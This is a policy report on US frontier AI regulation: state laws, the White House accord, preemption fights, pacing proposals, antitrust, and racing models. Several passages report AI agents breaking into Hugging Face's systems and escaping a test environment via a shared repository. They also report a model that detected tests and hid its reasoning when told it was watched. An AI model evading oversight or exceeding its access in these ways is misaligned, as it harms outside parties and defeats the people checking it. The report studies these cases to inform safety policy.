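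The accord covers the leading American developers at once, which no company's own policy can do. Each signatory knows that its main domestic rivals have agreed to the same four steps, so its board will find it harder to argue that outside audits put it at a disadvantage. But each company still chooses how strict its controls are. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly to agree on standards, and those meetings could eventually produce a common level of strictness.

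The accord also includes no commitment to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. That may explain why Mark Zuckerberg, who had suggested earlier that month that the industry didn't need to slow down together, called the accord a significant positive step.

An executive order of 2 June had already set up a voluntary federal review of advanced models before release. The requested access period is about a month, down from 90 days in an earlier draft (Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026)). The government did not publish the framework for these reviews. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a group of advocacy organisations, urged Trump to release it. Secrecy may protect sensitive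 test results, but the public then cannot tell whether one developer gets an easier review than another.

### Federal attempts to override the states

The Trump administration has been trying to override state AI laws, so far without a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists the attempts. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband funds. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, asked for comments on a statement that federal law implicitly overrides state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the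 power to override state AI laws.

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law that mainly requires giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new law dropped many of the safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have prompted the change, but if they did, federal pressure loosened a state's rules without the government having to win its case.

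Congress could override the states more securely. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A year later a House Republican and a House Democrat introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Whether the Act would have blocked Illinois's audits depends partly on what counts as new.

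The Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published an outline of a revised bill on 19 November, just after her party won both houses of Congress. The revised bill would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that she may proceed without her Republican co-author, who had not agreed to the changes. The current Congress had not passed either version by 1 December, so the state laws still stood.

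If Congress required an audit every two years, the original bill might bar Illinois from requiring one every year, while Trahan's outline would allow it. The yearly audit would then apply to every large developer that Illinois law reaches, so none of them could gain an advantage over the others by avoiding it. One strict state can therefore come close to setting a national rule, as long as developers would rather comply than leave the state. A federal maximum would prevent this. It would also stop states from correcting a level that Congress had set too low, much as every Chinese exchange was stuck with the same badly chosen thresholds in 2016.

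A draft House bill from June 2026 would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objects to a three-year override of state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". He would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government and matters such as fraud and children's safety to the states. In November, the country's governors, from both parties, asked Congress for a similar division.

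### Enforcement and changes in behaviour

SB 53 was the only one of the three state frontier laws in force by early December 2026, and California does not appear to have announced any penalty under it by then. The summer's incidents might have been an early test, but the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers deaths and injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developers to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. OpenAI's agents seriously damaged Hugging Face's security when they broke in, but nobody is known to have been hurt. Unless the agents deceived OpenAI in that way, OpenAI may not have had to report the attack under SB 53. Newsom's September order asked for advice on extending the reporting requirement to any loss of control.

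There is better evidence that the laws changed what developers publish than that they changed how developers act. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document because of California's law. None of the pauses described earlier seems to have been a response to a legal requirement, though the threat of stricter laws may have encouraged some of them.

The laws may affect safeguards more from 2028, when Illinois's auditors start work. A developer that knows an outsider will check its plan each year has a reason to do what it promised. It could also promise less before the audits begin.

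### Objections to the laws

Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argues that differing state rules burden smaller businesses most and could push some services out of states where compliance is too hard. CCIA's economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. That estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general.

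The frontier laws place few requirements on small firms. During the debate over SB 53, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed an audit requirement, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. Because the threshold is based on revenue, a start-up could raise billions from investors and train a very powerful model before it had much revenue, without having to publish a safety plan. According to SB 53's findings, smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future, and further laws may then be needed.

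The opposite suspicion is that the rules protect the biggest companies. In a post supporting SB 813 and its companion law, AB 1405, which requires AI auditors to register, OpenAI also urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A company with billions in revenue will hardly notice the cost of an audit, and may gain some protection in court from having one. SB 813 also requires the state's working groups on standards to include engineers from competing AI companies. Schelling's warning about who organises restraint applies here, since those engineers could favour tests that their employers already pass.

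Still, the frontier laws put the heaviest duties on companies like OpenAI and exempt most of their potential challengers, so they do not seem designed to protect incumbents. The risk of capture is greater in the standards, but the working groups must also include AI safety experts, and the state agency, not the companies, will publish the criteria.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the two auditing laws as premature, because national and international standards are still developing and California might fragment them. That worry is reasonable for a fixed test, which could be out of date within a year, but SB 813 doesn't set one. It directs the agency to align with existing standards where practicable and to review its criteria regularly. The objection would be stronger against a law that set a common level, and it is one reason to begin with each developer's own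 plan.

On 21 May, Trump called off the signing of the federal review order, saying of America's lead over China and other countries that he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway (2026), in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). A long review before each release could have reduced that lead, particularly if rivals are only months behind. This objection applies much less to the state laws, because a developer can publish its report on the day it releases a model and none of the laws makes it wait for approval.

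Foreign developers may have to follow some of the same rules. New York's law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York", according to IRMI, an insurance research company, and the EU's Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based. A Chinese company that sells to New Yorkers and meets both thresholds would have the same duties as OpenAI. A company that stays out of both markets would not, and neither law affects what it builds at home. This gap matters little when the duty is to publish a plan, but it would matter much more if the laws required developers to stop building.

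## Proposals for a common limit on AI

None of the laws and agreements that American AI developers work under makes them slow down. In 2026, many of the people who build the most capable models asked for a rule that would make them slow down, as long as it also applied to their rivals. They disagreed about what to limit and who should set the limit, and by early December none of their proposals had become law.

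### What the proposals would do

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* came out on 28 July. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, reports that 1,324 employees of leading AI companies signed it, including Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories feared that AI would soon automate AI research and speed it up beyond anyone's control. They wrote that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration" (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing the acceleration everywhere.

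The signers wanted the means to set a limit but did not propose one. Fortune (2026) called their wording careful and slightly vague, perhaps because of the regulatory climate. Anthropic had recently suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had delayed the full release of one of its own after officials raised concerns. The government could evidently hold back individual models without a standing rule.

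A letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) posted on 4 September asked developers not to wait for governments and to negotiate among themselves a pacing framework that third parties could verify.

Eight days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing AI development without halting it. He thought AI was starting to accelerate its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could hijack computers across the whole internet. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside each company, agreeing common standards and speed limits among developers in democratic countries, and coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

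On 30 November he outlined a federal law covering only frontier companies, those with the most advanced models. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists its five parts:

- Developers would assess a model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, as well as at release.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
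- Outside evaluators would have access to every frontier company similar to an employee's.
- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build later ones, except for safety work.
- Developers could not train or release models beyond certain capabilities unless their safety measures had improved to match.

Amodei suggested a number only for the waiting period, which a qualified agency could lengthen. The agency would also set the capability thresholds.

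*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier scheme for developers to pause together when a model fails a safety test, cites a survey in which 93% of 51 experts thought companies should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Those experts were judging what companies should do, which is easier to agree on than a rule that makes companies do it.

In June, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules that, according to Khan (2026), would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. Those laws mostly let each developer write its own plan, so copying them would not create a common limit. It later urged Congress to adopt mandatory safety requirements based on what models can do. On 30 November, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. The limits would rise as safeguards and human abilities improved,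 and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one.

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that this last proposal rests on an agreement among developers and gives governments no specific role. The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Amodei would have the law decide these questions.

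The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has proposed that the government cap the risk each company creates, as estimated by assessors. Such a rule could leave companies free to choose how they reduce the risk, but its effectiveness would depend on the accuracy of the estimates.

### Who supports a limit and who doesn't

Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed Amodei's September essay within hours. OpenAI's support may partly reflect its experience that autumn, when it stopped training and testing its most capable models. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company said this came at a "real competitive cost" and complained that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. This complaint fits the version of the two-firm game with two stable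 outcomes, in which a firm prefers to be strict if it is confident that the other will be.

Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Hoffman's *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg does not want to take part in a joint slowdown either. Opponents of pacing often compare it to OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries that agree on how much to produce. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy rules would stifle new companies that can't afford to comply.

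David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb fixed costs that small ones can't. Amodei's proposed law would exempt smaller companies, which answers much of the objection. But the exemption leaves a gap, since safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and modify.

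Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Amodei was relying on the industry to restrain itself. Amodei had compared his evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but Karpf replied that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. He also noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. The November proposal partly meets the objection about penalties because it would let regulators block training and releases, though Congress would first have to grant them that power.

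Little has happened outside the companies since October. Six METR researchers have had a level of access to new Claude models similar to that of Anthropic's staff since the middle of that month, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported on 2 December that there had been no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay. The new Democratic Congress may be more willing to pass a law, but Trump can veto it.

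Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects politicians to act eventually because the speed of progress will frighten them. If nobody has designed a workable limit by then, he thinks they will use blunt methods such as shutting down a company or banning new models. Even a planned limit can go wrong within days, as China's market-wide circuit breaker did.

### What a limit would measure

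Price bands work partly because computers can calculate them from public trades and anyone can check whether a venue has complied. No quantity that people have proposed limiting in AI is both as easy to measure as a trading price and as hard to game.

| Quantity | Who could measure it | How quickly | How to get around the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share price | Central processors, using public trades | Continuously | Very difficult |
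| Computing power | Data centres and inspectors | Continuously, with access | Label research as something else, or use chips more efficiently |
| Perplexity | Each developer, until there is a shared test | During training | Improve the model in ways the measure misses |
| Days since training | Evaluators inside the company | At once | Split a large advance into small ones |
| Risk | Expert assessors | Weeks or months | Pick lenient assessors, or train models that do well only in tests |
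| An agent's permissions | The software that runs the agent | At once | Divide a task among several agents |

Leicht thinks limits on inputs such as computing power are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but that they are also fairly easy to game. A developer could describe a research run as safety work or as service to customers. It could also get more out of the same chips. If a law froze computing power but efficiency kept tripling, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, progress would continue at about half its former rate. The slowdown could be larger, because researchers need computing power to find more efficient methods, or smaller, if AI finds them faster than people did.

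A fixed computing threshold also becomes less useful as training gets more efficient. The Decoder describes an Anthropic proposal to review the criteria for regulating a developer at least once a year and eventually to base them on what models can do. That would keep the rule up to date, but it would replace a simple count with a harder test.

OpenAI wants to use perplexity, alongside other tests, to measure capability. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options for each piece of text.

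Pachocki has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. One reason is that models divide text into pieces of different sizes. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, each giving it a probability of 1 in 4,096. If one divides the sentence into six pieces and the other into four, their perplexities are 4 and 8, because 4 to the sixth power and 8 to the fourth power both equal 4,096. Regulators could fix this by measuring perplexity per letter instead of per piece. Pachocki also acknowledged a harder problem, which is that perplexity does not measure the gains from having a model reason step by step. A developer close to a limit could improve its model that way without changing its perplexity.

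Companies usually want their models to do well in tests, but under a cap on capability they would gain from a bad score. Outsiders would therefore have to run the test themselves. They can't currently check OpenAI's figures, which come from its own internal code. OpenAI has promised to publish its perplexity over time even though the numbers are commercially sensitive, and Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common one.

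A waiting period is simpler because it only requires counting days. If each generation of models needs the previous one's help, a 90-day wait allows about four generations a year and a 60-day wait about six, however fast AI makes the rest of the work. Anthropic's 14-day rule would allow 26. The limit therefore matters most when research is fastest, which is when Amodei wants it to apply. But it covers only a "much more capable" model, and somebody has to define that phrase. A developer might avoid the wait by releasing three modest improvements instead of one large one. It might also make each generation a bigger advance, or describe research that speeds up development as safety work.

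Estimating risk is the most direct approach and the least like a price band. If assessors estimate that a company has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe this year, they can't check the estimate against past catastrophes of that kind, because there haven't been any. Tests of the models are also becoming less reliable. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model recognised about half the time that it was in a test. When testers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. OpenAI released the model although the testers said they couldn't tell whether it was safe.

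Careful assessment also takes time. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report came out in early November, when the July models it covered were more than three months old, and METR's estimate of the speed-up was still too wide to settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. Enforcing a risk cap would also depend on imprecise estimates. If the cap were 1% and two competent assessors estimated 0.5% and 3%, the government would need a rule for choosing between them, set before it knew which company would benefit.

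If developers choose their own assessors, they have a reason to choose lenient ones. Anthropic has proposed a system of rating and assigning assessors to prevent this. The American Conservative doubts that the assessor METR is independent, because part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about how close Anthropic's models were to a threshold, which is evidence against a simple bias toward the company. Rivals would still find it easier to accept assessors' findings if a regulator assigned the assessors.

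A cap on each company's risk also doesn't limit the total risk. If six companies each have a 0.5% annual chance of causing a catastrophe, and the chances are independent, the annual chance of at least one catastrophe is about 3%. A seventh company would raise it to about 3.4%. To cap the total, the government would have to divide the permitted risk among competitors, which would give every company a strong reason to lobby for a bigger share.

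### Limits on AI agents

The pacing proposals mainly concern building models. Companies also need limits on the agents they already use, such as how much an agent may spend, which systems it may enter and when it must ask a person. Some of these limits would be much easier to measure than the risk of a future model.

Currently, the company that sells an AI agent usually chooses its default settings, and the customer can change many of them. Anthropic's Claude Code asks before each action by default, but users often switch this off. Vendors therefore have a reason to make approvals easy to skip, as brokers had a reason to sell naked access. But there seems to be little public evidence on whether a vendor has won customers this way, and the fact that users switch approvals off does not prove that vendors are racing to remove them.

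Singapore's framework for agents comes closest to a common minimum, but it is guidance, and each organisation chooses its own limits, such as the payment size above which a person must approve. Neither Amodei's five principles nor OpenAI's November proposal sets a common cap on what a customer's agent may spend or do.

The case for a common minimum is stronger for limits on an agent's access than for limits on its spending. An owner bears most of the loss when an agent overspends, and so has good reason to set a cap. But if an agent breaks into someone else's computers, most of the damage falls on people who had no say in its permissions. A common rule on access could be a control mandate, such as a law that requires every company to enforce access limits outside the agent itself but leaves the details to the company, as the SEC did with brokers' credit thresholds.

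Spending limits can be exact, but they have to cover the right total. An agent that needs approval for any payment above $500 could still spend $4,990 without it by making ten payments of $499. A daily limit of $1,000 per agent would stop that, but a company running ten agents could still lose $10,000 in a day. The limit has to apply to the account that all the agents draw on, and the payment system has to check it before the money leaves. Knight Capital had such a limit for its account but never connected it to the software that sent the orders.

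Limits on the number of actions have the same weakness. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 1,200 agents escaped OpenAI's test environment in July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages. That averages about 60 messages each, so a cap of 100 per agent might have stopped only the busiest. Access limits can also leave a route open. The American Conservative reports that OpenAI thought it had isolated the agents from one another, but they communicated through a software repository that their environments shared.

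A rule could also require a person to approve certain actions. An inspector could easily count the approvals, but couldn't tell from the count whether anyone had thought about them. The Citigroup trader who caused the 2022 accident overrode hundreds of warnings. Approval works better for a few large decisions than for hundreds of small ones, which is another reason to put automatic caps on routine actions.

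### When competitors may agree to slow down

AI developers could agree on a common limit, but the agreement might be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between rivals, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever the reason for them. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

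Suppose two developers share a test that shows whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Each still decides for itself what to build and when to release it. If they instead agree that neither will train a larger model before June, the agreement can have an effect only by leaving their customers with weaker products than competition would have given them.

Lawyers mostly distinguish joint testing from an agreement to slow down. In Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026), the law firm Vinson & Elkins considers joint testing lawful under the rule of reason but calls the rule a weak basis for defending an agreement to slow down. A former Federal Trade Commissioner and a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division think companies need no antitrust exemption to work together on safety.

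On 18 September four users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company, also known as xAI) and Google in a federal court in San Francisco. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that they built the complaint from the companies' public statements, treating Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' supportive posts the same day as acceptance. Their case looks difficult, because praising an essay is not obviously an agreement to produce less, and Anthropic released a new model four days later. But a weak lawsuit can still make companies cautious. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, had already warned that the risk of antitrust scrutiny might deter even clearly beneficial cooperation.

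Antitrust law also makes it risky for a firm to promise to match a rival's limits. Lawfare quotes a leading developer that expects it would slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. In the two-firm game, a promise to copy a strict rival can keep both firms strict without a regulator, but an antitrust lawyer could see the same promise as an invitation to collude.

Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver that would let competing developers discuss joint limits on the pace of AI development, according to Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Companies also approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, which the Trump administration called "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing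 of the AI Frontier*, called the request a "ruse". Their suspicion of a broad exemption is reasonable, since companies could use it to delay products for reasons unrelated to safety.

Narrower proposals would reduce that danger. A proposal in Lawfare would have the Justice Department and the FTC announce that they will judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason, with legal safe harbours for responsible cooperation. Existing safe harbours, such as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, offer only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight. Such guidance would help with joint tests, but probably not much with an agreement to stop training. The White House accord gave its signatories no immunity, although the government had brought them together to regulate themselves.

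Developers would not need an antitrust exemption to obey a law that made all of them wait 90 days, because they would not be agreeing on anything. The price bands fall between a law and a private agreement, because the exchanges wrote them together but needed the SEC's approval. AI developers have no regulator that could approve a joint plan. Creating such a regulator might do more to bring about a common limit than an exemption would, because the regulator could reject terms that mainly protected the companies.

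### Limits across borders

A country can make foreign developers follow its rules as a condition of selling there, as New York and the European Union do. This works best for duties attached to a released model. A limit on training is harder to enforce abroad, because a company can use a model to build its successor without selling it.

If only American developers slow down, they use up their lead. Suppose they are a year ahead of Chinese developers and halve their pace, while the Chinese advance at the old American pace. After two years the Americans have made one year's progress, which gives them an extra year to work on safety, but the Chinese have caught up. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, so his plan would need a lead at least that long, slower progress in China, or an agreement. The Americans would lose less of their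 lead if Chinese developers depend on copying American advances, because the Chinese would then slow down too.

Amodei wants to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China while seeking cooperation on safety. The restrictions could preserve the lead that allows American developers to slow down, but they also give China a reason to distrust the offer. According to Alberto, the Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Leicht thinks the American lead is large enough that Congress might restrict American developers without a deal with China, and Mowshowitz also thinks the lead is larger than Amodei acknowledges.

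The two governments have started with an easier step, agreeing in September on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on further talks, which Amodei welcomed. The channel can help officials respond to an accident, but it doesn't limit what anyone builds. IFP, a US think tank, recommends using the talks to write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying that each side complies. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to develop verification techniques together. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, and Hassabis has endorsed the idea. Verifying compliance with that principle would require a measurable limit.

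Computing power is the obvious place to start, because advanced chips are physical objects that inspectors could locate and monitor. They would still have to find the large data centres in both countries and determine whether the chips were training a new model or serving customers. A 90-day wait would be harder to verify. Inspectors would need to know when a company finished training a model and what its researchers did with it afterwards. Each government would also have to let the other's inspectors, or someone both trusted, see work that it might regard as a military secret.

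## Formal models of one developer's restraint and a common rule

Supporters of pacing assume that a developer who slows down alone loses a lot and achieves little, while a rule for everyone would work much better. Economists and game theorists have modeled this claim mathematically, with several of the models dating from the autumn of 2026. Nobody has data on the kind of race the models describe, so they can't predict how much safer a rule would make the world. They are more useful for working out when a rule would help, and in some of them a rule does harm.

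### The race to the precipice

Most of this work goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), by Bova, Müller and Harack, restates and extends that paper's equations. Each team has a capability, which is how fast it could build very powerful AI if it ignored safety, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its level of safety is the chance of avoiding a disaster.

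A disaster is worth 0 to every team, and winning without one is worth 1. Losing without a disaster is worth 1 minus the team's "enmity", which measures how much it minds a rival's victory. With an enmity of 0.5, a rival's victory is half as bad as a disaster.

Suppose teams A and B know each other's capabilities, A leads by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If A chooses a safety of 0.4, B can win only with a safety below 0.2, which would give it an average payoff below 0.2. Losing would give B half of 0.4, or 0.2, so it has no reason to overtake. If A chose 0.6 instead, B could win with a safety just under 0.4 and get nearly 0.4, compared with 0.3 for losing. A therefore chooses 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. In general, the winner's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

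More teams make the race more dangerous because the leader's margin is usually smaller. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 83% with two teams and 92% with five. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that teams can become less safe when they know more about their position in the race.

Bova and colleagues tested a common rule that doesn't require measuring safety, in which every team promises to give part of the prize to good causes. Suppose the winner gives away half, and teams value a dollar given away at 60% of a dollar kept. Losing is then less bad, so B is less keen to overtake, and A can raise its safety to 0.64. The chance of disaster falls from 60% to 36%, and the average payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.51 for A and from 0.20 to 0.35 for B. The promise would take effect only if every team signed, so no team would risk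 being the only one to give. However, a winner who had become very rich and powerful might be hard to hold to the promise.

### When penalties for every unsafe developer do harm

In that model, a safer winner is always better for the group. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) instead studies a race in which safety precautions can take more money and time than they are worth. Two developers race for a large prize, and each either takes precautions at every step or never does. If an unsafe developer wins, it may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has earned.

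Suppose the prize is 100, an unsafe developer works 1.5 times as fast, and the race is short enough that earnings along the way hardly matter. If both developers are safe, each expects 50. If both are unsafe and the chance of disaster is 20%, each expects 40 but gets it in two-thirds of the time, which is like earning 60 in the time a safe race takes. The two developers together do better by being unsafe until the chance of disaster exceeds one in three.

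| Chance of disaster | Better for the two developers together | What developers tend to do |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

Developers in the model tend to copy whoever is earning more. In the middle row, an unsafe developer usually beats a safe one, so unsafe work spreads even though everyone would earn more without it. A penalty that slows down unsafe developers helps in these races. In the top row, the same penalty lowers welfare because it makes developers give up a faster method that suits them both. A regulator would need to know the risk in advance to penalise only the races where a penalty helps, and it usually doesn't know the risk early in a technology's life.

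Han and colleagues suggest letting developers choose whether to pledge to be safe, and punishing only those who break the pledge. In their simulations, most developers don't pledge when the risk is low. At moderate risk, the most successful strategy is to pledge, be safe with others who pledge, be unsafe against anyone who refuses, and punish cheats. The scheme depends on punishment that hurts the cheat much more than the punisher. With weak punishment, some developers pledge falsely and get away with it.

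Welfare here means the developers' combined earnings, and a disaster costs only the developer who took the risk. A 20% chance of disaster may be acceptable if that means a failed product. The top row would be very different if a disaster could kill members of the public. The result is a good reason not to penalise every risk a company takes with its own money, but it is a poor guide to catastrophic risk.

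A penalty also requires someone to notice unsafe work. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds private regulators to the same race, each of which can pay for better detection. If the government rewards regulators only for catching unsafe developers, they earn little once developers behave well, so they stop investing in detection. It works better to pay them unless they miss something they should have caught. This payment rule would also suit the independent assessors in the pacing proposals, who would otherwise earn more when companies behaved less safely.

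### What a month of delay costs

The economist Li Gan makes the most direct comparison between one developer's restraint and a common rule in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The paper models a race between labs from the point where AI automates machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. A larger share lets the lab finish sooner but leaves it less time to learn how to make its models safe. A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's future earnings.

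Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−hazard). The two are almost equal when the hazard is small, so a hazard of 0.01 is about a 1% chance of catastrophe. A hazard of 1.39 is a 75% chance.

The question is how much a month of delay has to reduce the hazard before a lab will accept it. The answer depends on four quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Gan's value |
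|---|---|---|
| N | Number of labs | 3 |
| r | Cost of waiting one month for future earnings | 0.25% |
| k | How much a head start helps: each month multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^k | 0.075 |
| p | Share of the labs' total future value that goes to whoever wins the market | 0.5 |

Let V be the fall in hazard if all N labs delay by a month. Each lab accounts for an equal part of the hazard, so one lab that delays alone reduces it by only V/N, or a third of V with three labs.

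The delay costs that lab r, plus some of its chance of winning the market. With three equal labs, each has a one-in-three chance. A month's delay lowers it by k × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 1.7 percentage points. Given how much of the lab's value depends on winning, this costs it 2.5% of that value, which is k(N − 1)p/N in symbols. The lab therefore accepts the month only if

V/N ≥ r + k(N − 1)p/N.

Multiplying both sides by N gives

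V ≥ Nr + k(N − 1)p = 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25%,

which Gan rounds to 8.3%.

Under a common rule, all three labs delay together. The hazard falls by the full V and no lab's chance of winning changes, so each lab loses only r. The labs should accept a month's delay if V is at least 0.25%, a threshold 33 times lower than for a lab delaying alone. For example, if a month's delay reduced the hazard by 2%, all three labs would gain by delaying together, but none would delay alone.

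Of the 8.25%, ordinary impatience accounts for 0.25 points. Another 0.5 comes from each lab counting only a third of the danger it would remove, and the remaining 7.5 comes from competition for the market. The labs choose very different speeds as a result:

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
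| Speed doesn't help win the market | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

A research share of 0.06% still leaves a lab with more computing power for research after 69 months than its entire original stock. This is because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which multiplies the stock by about 2,900 over that time. A delay of one year, the lower end of what Amodei hopes for, reduces the risk by much less than the full common rule does.

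Labs would also slow down if they all published every capabilities finding immediately, because none could get ahead and each would bear the full danger its research added to the shared frontier. Gan calls this the ideal form of open source. Real companies release models late and keep some research private, and anything they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

### One lab's restraint and the White House accord

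Gan also calculated what happens if one lab limits its research while the other two respond as they like:

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab does this | Risk if all must | Share of the common rule's benefit achieved alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

A single lab lowers the risk from 75% to 57% by nearly stopping its research, but it would then finish about four years after its rivals. By Gan's formula, its chance of winning the market would fall from one in three to about 1%.

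This seems to contradict Anthropic's argument that a careful developer who pauses alone could leave everyone less safe. However, the labs in the model don't learn from each other's safety research, so the model leaves out the loss Anthropic fears most. The rivals' reaction also depends on how much of the labs' value comes from the prize. They slow down in these examples, but if that share were smaller, they would respond to a little restraint by speeding up. Gan's baseline is exactly on the boundary between these two reactions.

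Gan concludes that the voluntary White House accord will not slow the race, because it covers controls and audits but leaves each lab free to choose its speed. Turning the same commitments into law would not change this. The audits could still lead labs to do more safety work. If every lab raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk in a race would fall from 75% to about 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to about 4%.

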